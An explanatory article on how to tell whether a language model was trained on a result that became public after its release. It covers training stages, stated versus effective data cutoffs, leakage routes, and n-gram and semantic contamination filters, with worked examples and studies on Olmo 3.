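# How to Establish What a Language Model Was Trained On When a Result Becomes Public After Its Release

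## How and when does a text get into a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the program on an enormous quantity of text and other material and adjust the weights as they go. Such models now solve open problems in mathematics as well as examination questions, and each success raises the question of whether the model worked out the answer or had already been trained on it. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains a test item, its answer or a close equivalent.

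The date of a paper can rule out that paper as a model's source without ruling out earlier accounts of the same solution. Suppose a company releases a model in March, the model solves a problem in May, and a mathematician publishes a solution in June. The model cannot have copied the June paper, but the mathematician may have had the argument since October and described it at a seminar in December. The company may have collected training material until a few weeks before the release, or changed the model in April without changing its name. The model may also have had a web browser in May. Whether it could have seen the solution depends on what went into it at each stage of training and what it could read while it worked.

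### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training in enough detail to show what a single item of data looks like.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. Each training example is a stretch of a document, such as part of a web page, a paper or a file of code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. If the document contains a theorem and its proof, the adjustment makes the model more likely to follow that theorem with that proof. Olmo 3's pre-training mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from web pages and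 14% from academic PDFs. The developers repeated the web pages they rated highest, up to seven times.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition, and applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training, usually one that mixes specialised material such as mathematics and code with general text. Olmo 3's mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens, and a typical item is a problem with a worked solution. For one portion, the developers took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark, generated 100 similar problems from each, and added solutions in Python and conversational English. Step-by-step reasoning by other language models makes up about 8% of the mix.

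A short further stage of training on long documents completes the base model, which is the model before post-training. Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on many worked problems, although the name "base model" suggests training on raw text alone.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate complete example answers to requests. The larger of Olmo 3's two reasoning models trained on about 2.25 million pairs of requests and answers. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. This matters for dating the training data, because a solution that one of those models had learned could pass to Olmo 3 even if no page in Olmo 3's web crawl contained it. Preference tuning comes next, and teaches the model to favour the better of two answers to the same request.

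Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. Each training item is a problem with a way to check the answer, but no example answer for the model to imitate. Olmo 3's reasoning models used roughly 100,000 of these items. A program checks mathematics problems by comparing the model's final answer with a stored reference answer, and checks code by running it against a set of tests.

Developers filter their data for contamination. Ettinger and colleagues searched the mid-training and post-training data for overlaps with the benchmarks they planned to use, and removed what they found. But such a filter needs a list of test items to search for, and an open research problem won't be on that list unless someone thinks to add it.

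### How a reward can teach an answer

*ReSyn* (2026) sets out the general procedure. The training program gives the model a question, and the model writes several attempts, a₁ to a_G. A verifier V scores each attempt, so that r = 1 for a right answer and r = 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. In Olmo 3's version the size of the push, called the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group:

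A_i = r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

In an invented example, a problem asks for a whole number, the right answer is 41, and the verifier's file contains only "41". The model makes eight attempts, and one ends in 41. The average reward is 1/8, so the lucky attempt has an advantage of 7/8 and each of the others −1/8. The update raises the probability of every token in the lucky attempt. On a later pass, three of the eight attempts end in 41, each with an advantage of 5/8, and the update raises the probability of their tokens too. After enough passes, nearly every attempt ends in 41. Once all eight do, the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing more from the problem.

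The model has never read a solution. Anyone who searches the training text for one will find the question and, in a separate file, a two-digit number. Yet the model now answers 41 when it meets this question, and perhaps when it meets a paraphrase. It may not have learned a sound method either: an attempt that reached 41 through two mistakes that cancelled out earned the same reward as a correct derivation. (Researchers have looked for the traces that such training leaves in a model's behaviour.)

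If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are again all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that gets the right answer once in a hundred tries has about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight (1 − 0.99⁸). If it gets the right answer once in a million tries, the chance is under one in a hundred thousand. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore teach a number, a short formula or a yes or no far more easily than a long proof. Even a yes or no can be valuable, since a model that has learned that a conjecture is false will not waste effort trying to prove it. Ettinger and colleagues also used graded rewards for general conversation, where a second language model compares the attempt with a reference text and gives a score between 0 and 1. Such partial credit could gradually move a model towards a longer text.

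A verifier's file can contain a reference answer only if someone has already solved the problem. A research result can therefore reach a model this way only if a person had it before the model did, so the dates again need checking. A program can check solutions to some problems without a reference answer, for example by running tests on code. A model may solve such a problem during training and merely repeat the solution after release. The solution is still the model's own work, but the model found it earlier than it seems.

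### The dates that matter

A careful timeline needs more than the release of the model and the publication of the paper. It needs:

- the day someone first found the result;
- the day it first circulated, whether in a draft, a talk, an email or a forum post;
- the day of formal publication;
- the last day on which the developer collected each kind of training data;
- the day the developer froze the checkpoint that did the work, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training;
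- the days on which the model did the work.

A solution could have entered a model through a given kind of training data if it reached one of the developer's sources for that data before collection ended. The date of formal publication is often the least useful, because it only marks the latest time the result could have begun to circulate.

In the March example, the mathematician finds the proof in October and gives the seminar in December, and an audience member summarises it on a forum in January. The company ended its web crawl in November, so the crawl cannot contain the forum post. But the company kept buying mathematics problems from specialists until it froze the checkpoint in February, so a specialist who attended the seminar could have turned the result into a training problem in time. The June publication has no bearing on whether this happened, and we cannot tell from the timeline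 alone.

The sources in real collections also end at different dates. In Olmo 3, the earliest and latest of these dates are more than two years apart. The Wikipedia articles stop in March 2023, the papers from the preprint server arXiv in April 2023, the mathematics web pages in September 2024, and the general web crawl on 31 December 2024. A further crawl of scientific and educational sites, which the developers used in mid-training, continued until 3 June 2025. A paper that appeared on arXiv in 2024 is too late for the arXiv portion but could still have been included through the academic PDFs, which the institute gathered until December 2024.

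For the leading commercial models, the gap between collection and release can be very short. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company's web crawling ended in about May 2026, but that it collected some data as late as 6 August. The model went on sale in the European Union four weeks later, on 3 September. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports some data from July 2026, the month the company released the model.

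A model's name does not always identify a single checkpoint. For some older Claude models, a short name automatically pointed to the newest version, as Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* explained, so the same request could reach different weights in different months. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has tied each model name to one fixed set of weights and given any update a new name. Training can also resume after a release. The Olmo 3 developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on the same data and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The model's score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 72.5 to 78.1. If a company instead trained further on new data and kept the old version number, outsiders could not tell which model had solved a problem.

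### The routes, and what a cutoff covers

A training cutoff is the date after which a developer says it collected no training data. Taken literally, it applies to all the data used to train the model, but the date a developer advertises may cover less. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as trained on "publicly available information through July 2025", wording that doesn't cover private data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, two months before the latest data in its own summary.

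| Route | How a solution travels | Does a training cutoff cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Web pages, papers, code and forum posts, mostly in pre-training and mid-training | Yes |
| Purchased or expert-written problems | Example answers for fine-tuning; problems with reference answers for reinforcement learning | Only if the date includes private and post-training data |
| Users' conversations | Drafts and questions that people typed into a chatbot or coding tool | Only if the date includes user data |
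| Text by other models | Worked solutions from a model that had already learned the result | It dates the writing of the text, not the other model's knowledge |
| Tool access | Pages or files that the model opens during the work | No |
| Hints in the prompt | Whatever the people who set the task choose to tell the model | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic report using all four training routes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a public web archive and its own crawl, private data from third parties, tasks it created with vendors and experienced professionals, and text from its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It may also train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who sent feedback or otherwise allowed the use of their data, and possibly material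 from its employees' use of unreleased models. Neither document lists individual items, so a reader can learn which routes were used but not which texts came through them. A developer with no chatbot of its own can also train on users' conversations. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, for example, includes more than 76,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots.

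Training changes a model's weights, so what the model learned stays available in every later conversation. A page that the model opens with a tool during a task enters only its working text for that task and leaves the weights unchanged. A model that looked the answer up in May was not contaminated by its training data, but it did not reach the answer on its own either. An investigator can switch the tools off and try again, or read the log of what the model opened, but cannot switch off pre-training.

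The same is true of text in the prompt, which users do not always know is there. Willison (2026) reproduced part of Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude, which describe the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026. They also state that these events came after Claude's training-data cutoff and that Claude knows of them only from the notice. A user who got a correct answer about the suspension might wrongly conclude that the stated cutoff was false.

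In one case from September 2026, text reached a model by several routes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The model behind the agents had been in training since 28 August. The agents worked from 1 to 5 September, and in that time OpenAI moved them to a further-trained version of the model, so no single checkpoint produced the proof. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. The researchers also gave them a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which other agents in the project had found, and passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

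OpenAI launched the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven with a million-dollar prize for each. The rumour, which OpenAI later traced to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, contained no mathematics, but it suggested that such problems were within reach. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, however, quotes the company as saying that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system.

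## What does a stated training cutoff tell us?

For most models, the advertised cutoff is the only date that outsiders can easily find. A cutoff that covered every kind of training data would settle many disputes, but the leading companies publish several dates for the same model, and these often differ.

### What the developers publish

OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a single date, a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. In the summary that EU law requires, OpenAI reports data from as late as 6 August, 98 days later. The form asks for the latest date of collection, and the company answered that the data come from varying periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Taken literally, this limits only some of the data, although OpenAI presumably meant that none was collected later. The company also applies its account of the types and quantities of data to all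 later releases of the model, but gives no dates for those releases.

Anthropic distinguishes two cutoff dates. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a "training data cutoff". Both are June 2026 for this model, which came out on 1 September 2026. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* its training data run to July 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* gave June 2026 for all four of the company's newest models and referred readers to another site for the two separate cutoffs.

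Google's stated cutoffs can vary by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which describes the model that 3.7 Flash was built on, gives the same March 2026 cutoff without that warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* includes the warning again. The likeliest explanation is that Google pre-trained the family on text up to January 2025 and later added newer material on some subjects, though the company does not say so.

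None of these product pages makes clear whether the date covers post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes both pre-training and post-training but gives one cutoff, June 2026, for the whole model. The EU summaries should be clearer because, under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they are meant to cover data from all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The developer must give the month and year of the latest data and state whether the model continues to be trained on new data after that date.

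Companies do not always say when their training data ends. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Google gave the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, January 2025, as the latest date, and added that it may periodically update its models after that. Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in the EU in November 2025, and the same summary covers later models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the date puts no upper limit on the data for any of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have no summary. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which runs the tracker *GPAI Training Transparency*, looked for one and did not find it. The lab also grades summaries from A+ to F. For usefulness, it gave those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+, and that of Gemini 3 Pro a C.

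| Model | Advertised knowledge cutoff | Latest training data, where the developer gives it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | Repeats the knowledge cutoff |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026, or January 2025 in some domains | None found |

Outsiders mostly have to trust these dates. The European Commission's AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and can fine the developer if it hasn't, but the office will not check whether a particular work was in the training data.

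### Measuring the cutoff from outside

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from the model's behaviour. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) introduced the idea of a separate effective cutoff for each source. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, for example, is the date of the version of Wikipedia that the model fits best.

The measure of fit is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

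PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Low perplexity can mean that the model has trained on the text, but it can also mean that the text is easy to predict.

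Comparing versions of the same document avoids most of that problem. Suppose an encyclopedia's sentence about a town is ten tokens long, and only one token, the mayor's name, changed between 2021 and 2023. The model gives each of the nine shared tokens a probability of 0.5, the old mayor's name 0.4 and the new mayor's name 0.1. The perplexity is 2.05 for the 2021 sentence and 2.35 for the 2023 sentence. The model therefore fits the older version better, and the difference must come from the name because the other tokens are the same.

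Cheng and colleagues did this on a large scale, with dated versions of the same documents from 2016 to 2023. They plotted each model's perplexity against the version date and took the lowest point of the curve as the effective cutoff. This cutoff often differed from the date the developers had reported. To find out why, they examined training collections that were open to inspection and found two causes.

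New web crawls contain old text. A crawl from 2023, for example, includes copies of Wikipedia articles that were made in 2019 and never updated. Even if the developer adds the latest official copy of Wikipedia, the training data will still contain the older versions.

The other cause is that duplicate removal fails. Developers try to keep only one copy of each text, but a program that looks for identical passages will miss paraphrases and versions of an article that differ by a few edits. If eight slightly different copies from 2019 survive next to one from 2023, the model trains on the old wording eight times as often as the new.

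A model with that mixture would have an effective cutoff of 2019, yet it trained on the 2023 article. An effective cutoff therefore shows which version of a source most influenced the model, but gives little information about the newest text in the training data. This is useful to someone who wants up-to-date answers, but much less so to someone who wants to rule out that a proof was in the training data, because one late copy might be enough for the model to learn it. The method also needs the model's probability for every token of a chosen text, which researchers can compute for open models but generally cannot get for the leading commercial ones.

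*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) takes the effective cutoffs of eight models from Cheng and colleagues' curves and adds cutoffs for five more models, measured with the same code. The researchers also tested small OLMo 2 models, an earlier generation of the Olmo family, on 18 facts that change regularly. They asked about each fact in three phrasings and worked out in which years each answer would have been correct. The models' training data ended in about 2023. Some answers were current and others were out of date, whereas a model with a consistent sense of the date would give answers that were all right for roughly the same year. A single question about a recent fact could therefore put the cutoff in the wrong year.

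### Asking about events month by month

Even when a commercial model does not provide probabilities, researchers can ask it about events from successive months and see when its accuracy drops. In the invented example below, a developer collects data until 31 July. A researcher then asks the model 200 four-option questions about each month's events. Random guessing would get 25% right. If *a* is the share of correct answers, and the model guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer, the share it can answer without guessing is (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75.

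| Month of the events | Correct answers | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|
| January | 82% | 76% |
| February | 79% | 72% |
| March | 73% | 64% |
| April | 61% | 48% |
| May | 46% | 28% |
| June | 34% | 12% |
| July | 27% | 3% |
| August | 25% | 0% |

The table shows no sharp break. A company that wanted to advertise a reliable date might choose March, and a researcher looking for the month in which knowledge drops below half would choose April. June is the last month in which the model clearly does better than chance. With 200 questions, the standard error is about three percentage points, so July's 27% is within one standard error of chance, even though the developer was still collecting data on the last day of that month.

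The last months look empty because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. An election in January produces news reports that week, analysis in the spring, an encyclopedia article that grows all year, and mentions in thousands of later pages. Training data that ends in July includes six months of writing about that election, but only a few days of writing about an event in late July. Models usually learn a fact better the more often it appears in training, so their knowledge of the final months is weaker even when the data is complete up to its last day. This would explain why Anthropic's reliable date for Haiku 4.5 is months before the end of its training data.

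Low scores on recent news are therefore weak evidence that a model did not train on a recent proof. A proof may only ever appear in one or two documents, so the lack of later commentary matters less. A developer may also have included a July result in a set of reinforcement learning problems and trained on it many times, while that month's elections and football matches appeared in only a few web pages.

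The calculation in the table also depends on the model guessing at random when it does not know. *Reading or Remembering?*, a study of models that read central-bank statements for economic forecasters, questions that assumption. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses what it calls date-only probes: the researchers give the model a date and ask about an outcome that it could know only from later text. A model that has never seen the outcome can still do better than chance, for instance because inflation that has been rising often continues to rise. The researchers therefore compare checkpoints from one family of models with known, successive cutoffs. If a checkpoint does better on outcomes that its training data could have contained than on later ones, memory is a more plausible explanation than good guessing. (Such families of models, trained only on text from before a chosen date, have other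 uses in checking claims of discovery.)

This comparison could not show whether a model remembers individual quarters, because the study found too few mixed outcomes within a single year. For example, if inflation rose in all four quarters of 2021, a model that had learned only that inflation rose that year would get every quarter right. Dating a model's knowledge to within a month or two requires many events whose outcomes vary within that time.

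### Asking the model for its cutoff

A model's own answer about its training cutoff is unreliable because the model has no record of when its developer collected the data. The answer comes from whatever its training text and instructions contain about cutoffs, which may include descriptions of older models, example answers from fine-tuning, or a date in the prompt. If the model instead estimates the date from what its training data covers, the thin coverage of the last months will make the estimate too early.

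In May 2026, a user posted *Stealth Model Swap?* on OpenAI's developer forum, reporting that GPT-5.5 had given its training cutoff as June 2024. The user suspected that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model. This is one person's account, and GPT-5.5 could easily have given the wrong date. The answer is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI switched models or that the model's cutoff was June 2024.

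### Leakage in tests on past events

Forecasting research depends heavily on cutoffs. Researchers would ideally test whether a model can predict events by asking about the future and waiting, but it is quicker to ask about events that happened after the model's cutoff and treat the answers as forecasts. If the training data includes text from after the stated cutoff, the answers may come from that text instead of from prediction. For example, a researcher who relied on GPT-6 Astra's April cutoff might test it on events from May, June and July, although OpenAI was collecting training data until August.

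Some studies have reported that language models match or beat human forecasters. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined earlier work in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and concluded that such claims need more caution, partly because information from after the supposed forecast date can get into a test in many ways. They also doubted that good results on these tests would carry over to real forecasting. Their analysis and examples of flawed evaluations show that such leakage can make a result untrustworthy, but they don't give a general figure for how much it raises scores.

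The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes feature leakage from parametric leakage. In feature leakage, researchers give the model information that was not available on the forecast date, such as a revised economic statistic instead of the figure first published. They can fix this by reconstructing what was known on that date. In parametric leakage, the outcome is already in the model's weights, and cleaning the test data will not remove it. Some researchers set an information cutoff for the test and show the model nothing from after it, but according to the survey, a risk of parametric leakage remains.

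It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on later text. If a model is given a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve and predicts rising inflation, the prediction may be based on the statement's wording, but training on commentary from 2022 could produce the same prediction. One check is to compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the suspect model, but according to *Reading or Remembering?* this needs more data than an economic series provides. The problem is worse for a mathematical result, which has only one outcome.

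### What a cutoff can exclude for one result

A model cannot have learned a solution in training if nobody had that solution until after the developer collected the last training data for the checkpoint that produced the result. This holds for every form of training, and we can conclude it without searching the data.

Suppose that all of GPT-6 Astra's training data really does end on 6 August and that the model has not changed since its September release. If a mathematician first found a proof on 20 August, the model did not train on that proof. If the model produces the same proof with its tools switched off and no hints in the prompt, it must have found the argument itself or drawn on an older source. A cutoff date cannot rule out older sources, such as an unnoticed 1987 paper with an equivalent theorem or the lemmas that made the proof easy.

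Suppose the mathematician found the proof on 10 June and posted it on 25 June. The model might still have been trained on it, despite the advertised cutoff of 30 April. OpenAI's own web crawl ended in about May and probably missed the proof, but the company was still gathering some data in July. Its summary does not give separate dates for the private datasets, the problems written by specialists or the user conversations, so any of them might have contained the proof. If the mathematician had instead found it in February and shared a draft in March, even the crawl could have picked it up, whatever publication date the journal later gave.

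In these last two cases, the dates show only that the model could have trained on the proof. Nearly everything written before August was also available, and most of it had no effect on any particular answer. Researchers who compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff average over many problems, so a few wrong dates need not ruin the result. With a single proof, one document in the training data from after the stated cutoff is enough to make the cutoff useless as evidence of originality.

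## If the training data can be searched, does that settle it?

When the dates leave open whether a model trained on a solution, the next step is to search the training data for it. Only the developers can do this for the leading commercial models, so outsiders have to look for signs in the models' output. Olmo 3 is one of the few models with public training data. Ettinger and colleagues released the data they used at every stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and the larger collections from which they selected the base model's text. They also released intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher who finds a suspicious text can compare the model before and after the stage that included it.

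### Searching trillions of words

Scanning trillions of words for every query would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array, an index that lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For "the cat saw the dog", the order is position 2 ("cat saw the dog"), then 5 ("dog"), 3, 1 and 4. The two occurrences of "the", at positions 1 and 4, are now next to each other. The index groups the occurrences of every phrase this way, so a computer can find them all by repeatedly halving the list. Five trillion positions need only about 42 halvings. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counted a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

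*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to compare a model's answers with its training data. The tool covers all the training stages of the OLMo 2 models, which total 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. It first finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It then keeps the least likely passages, which tend to be long or to contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Finally, it merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

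OLMoTrace finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, a change that doesn't affect what the code does. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token fragments because few contained a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

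### Matching by shared word sequences

Developers use the same kind of matching to remove test items from their data. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. In Olmo 3's post-training data, Ettinger and colleagues removed a training example if it contained at least half of a test item's 8-grams. Here is an invented test item, with words in place of tokens for simplicity:

"A farmer has 17 sheep and buys 5 more each week. After how many weeks will she own exactly 62 sheep?"

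The item has 21 words and so 14 overlapping 8-grams. The first runs from "A" to "5", the second from "farmer" to "more", and so on. If a web page has the same problem without the word "exactly", only the last three 8-grams are missing. The page still contains 11 of the 14, or 79%, and the filter removes it. Another page has this:

"Starting with 17 ewes, a woman adds five to her flock every seven days. When does the flock reach 62?"

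The two texts have the same arithmetic and the same answer, nine weeks, but they share no two consecutive words, so the filter keeps the page, along with any solution printed below the problem. Replacing "5" with "five" and "will" with "does" in the original would also have been enough, because this changes the eighth and sixteenth words, and each of the 14 8-grams contains one of them.

Searching for shorter sequences would catch more paraphrases, but it would also flag unrelated texts, since many school problems contain the words "after how many weeks". Ettinger and colleagues had to make exceptions for stock phrases and, in mathematics, for 8-grams consisting mostly of single characters. These exceptions avoid false matches, but they could also cause the search to miss a formula that reveals the answer.

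For the mid-training data they wrote a more elaborate tool, decon. It samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals, and when one of them matches a test item it checks the text on either side. The overlap between a training passage and a test question is

O = Σ idf(x) / Σ idf(y)

where x runs over the n-grams that the two have in common, y runs over all the n-grams of the question, and idf is a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams. The answer counts too, normally for a quarter of the final score, but the search starts from the question. A page that gives the right answer to a differently worded question would therefore get past it.

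Most developers seem to rely on methods like these. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes the popularity of n-gram matching to its simplicity and its ability to handle very large collections. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared what developers had disclosed about nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named looks for matching strings of text, using n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions a filter based on meaning but does not describe it. Newer releases either left the subject out or referred readers to older documents. Some smaller projects go further. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for computer security, supplements the usual 8-gram filter with a search for texts with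 similar meaning.

### Looking for the same problem in different words

Spiesberger and colleagues wanted to know how much such filters miss. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the item, whatever the wording. They call training on such texts soft contamination.

They searched Olmo 3's data with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

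cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers embedded all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, but only a 1% sample of the pre-training and mid-training data. That came to about 260 gigabytes of text. For two programming benchmarks, they then took up to 100 of the closest matches to each test item from each of five datasets. One language model judged whether each match was a duplicate of the test item, and a stronger one rechecked those the first had flagged.

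All the items in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of the harder problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The researchers found none for MuSR, a set of computer-generated murder mysteries. The logic puzzles of ZebraLogic had few semantic duplicates, but at least 49.5% of the test set appeared word for word in the reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team publishes everything and filters its data, but it evidently missed these copies and reported scores on the benchmark. It has since corrected the error.

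The MBPP result is less surprising than it sounds. One exercise asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a line of code from the web that computes it. A large collection of code is very likely to contain such a line.

The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because their search missed some duplicates, but false matches raise the counts. Each problem had up to 500 pairs, and at 500 pairs an error rate of 0.5% would give about 92% of problems at least one false match (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). The first judge made no such errors on the 46 human-labelled CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or merely related, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out a 0.5% rate. The second judge will have removed some false matches. False matches hardly matter for MBPP, because about 40% of the closest matches counted as duplicates.

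The researchers also ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9%. Together they caught 0.6% of the MBPP pairs, partly because Ettinger and colleagues had already filtered much of the data against MBPP and removed the easy cases.

### What training on duplicates does

To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested it on the original items from both halves, and on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over. For comparison, they trained it on the texts from Olmo 3's data that were closest to the test items without being duplicates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and ranges cover several versions of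 the duplicates or similar texts.

| Benchmark (related benchmark) | Fine-tuned on | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
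| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on either kind of duplicate raised the model's MuSR score by about 20 points, and the model did just as well on mysteries whose duplicates it had never trained on. It can't have recalled those answers, so it must have become better at this type of puzzle. Yet its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the improvement extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

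The other two benchmarks fit this description less well. Semantic duplicates did little to raise the ZebraLogic score, and one version lowered it by more than eight points. The model had also already trained on many items in the "other half", because its reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of them. Semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks, by nearly 12 points, and shallow generalization isn't supposed to transfer like that.

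The case for shallowness therefore depends mainly on MuSR, for which TrueDetective was a poor choice of related benchmark. Random guessing on TrueDetective gets about 24%, and the model started at 28%, so the stories may have been too hard for it to show any improvement. The similar texts were also a weak match. The highest cosine similarity between a MuSR item and anything in the data was about 0.4, and none of the matches resembled a MuSR mystery. The comparison shows that loosely related text does not help, but it does not show whether a duplicate helps more than any other mystery of the same type would.

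The researchers then tried a more realistic dose. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, which works out at 4 duplicates of a given item in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and put these 500 texts into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, replacing 500 of them. They trained three base models on this set, on a clean set, and on a set with exact copies instead. After ten passes through the data, the models that had trained on semantic duplicates scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than those trained on clean data:

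| Base model | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

These are gains of 10 to 11 points on mysteries with no duplicates in the training data. The gains were 13 to 17 points on mysteries that had semantic duplicates. When the duplicates were exact copies, the two Qwen models got 99% and 100% of the copied mysteries right, so a model can memorise one half of a benchmark and still improve on the other half.

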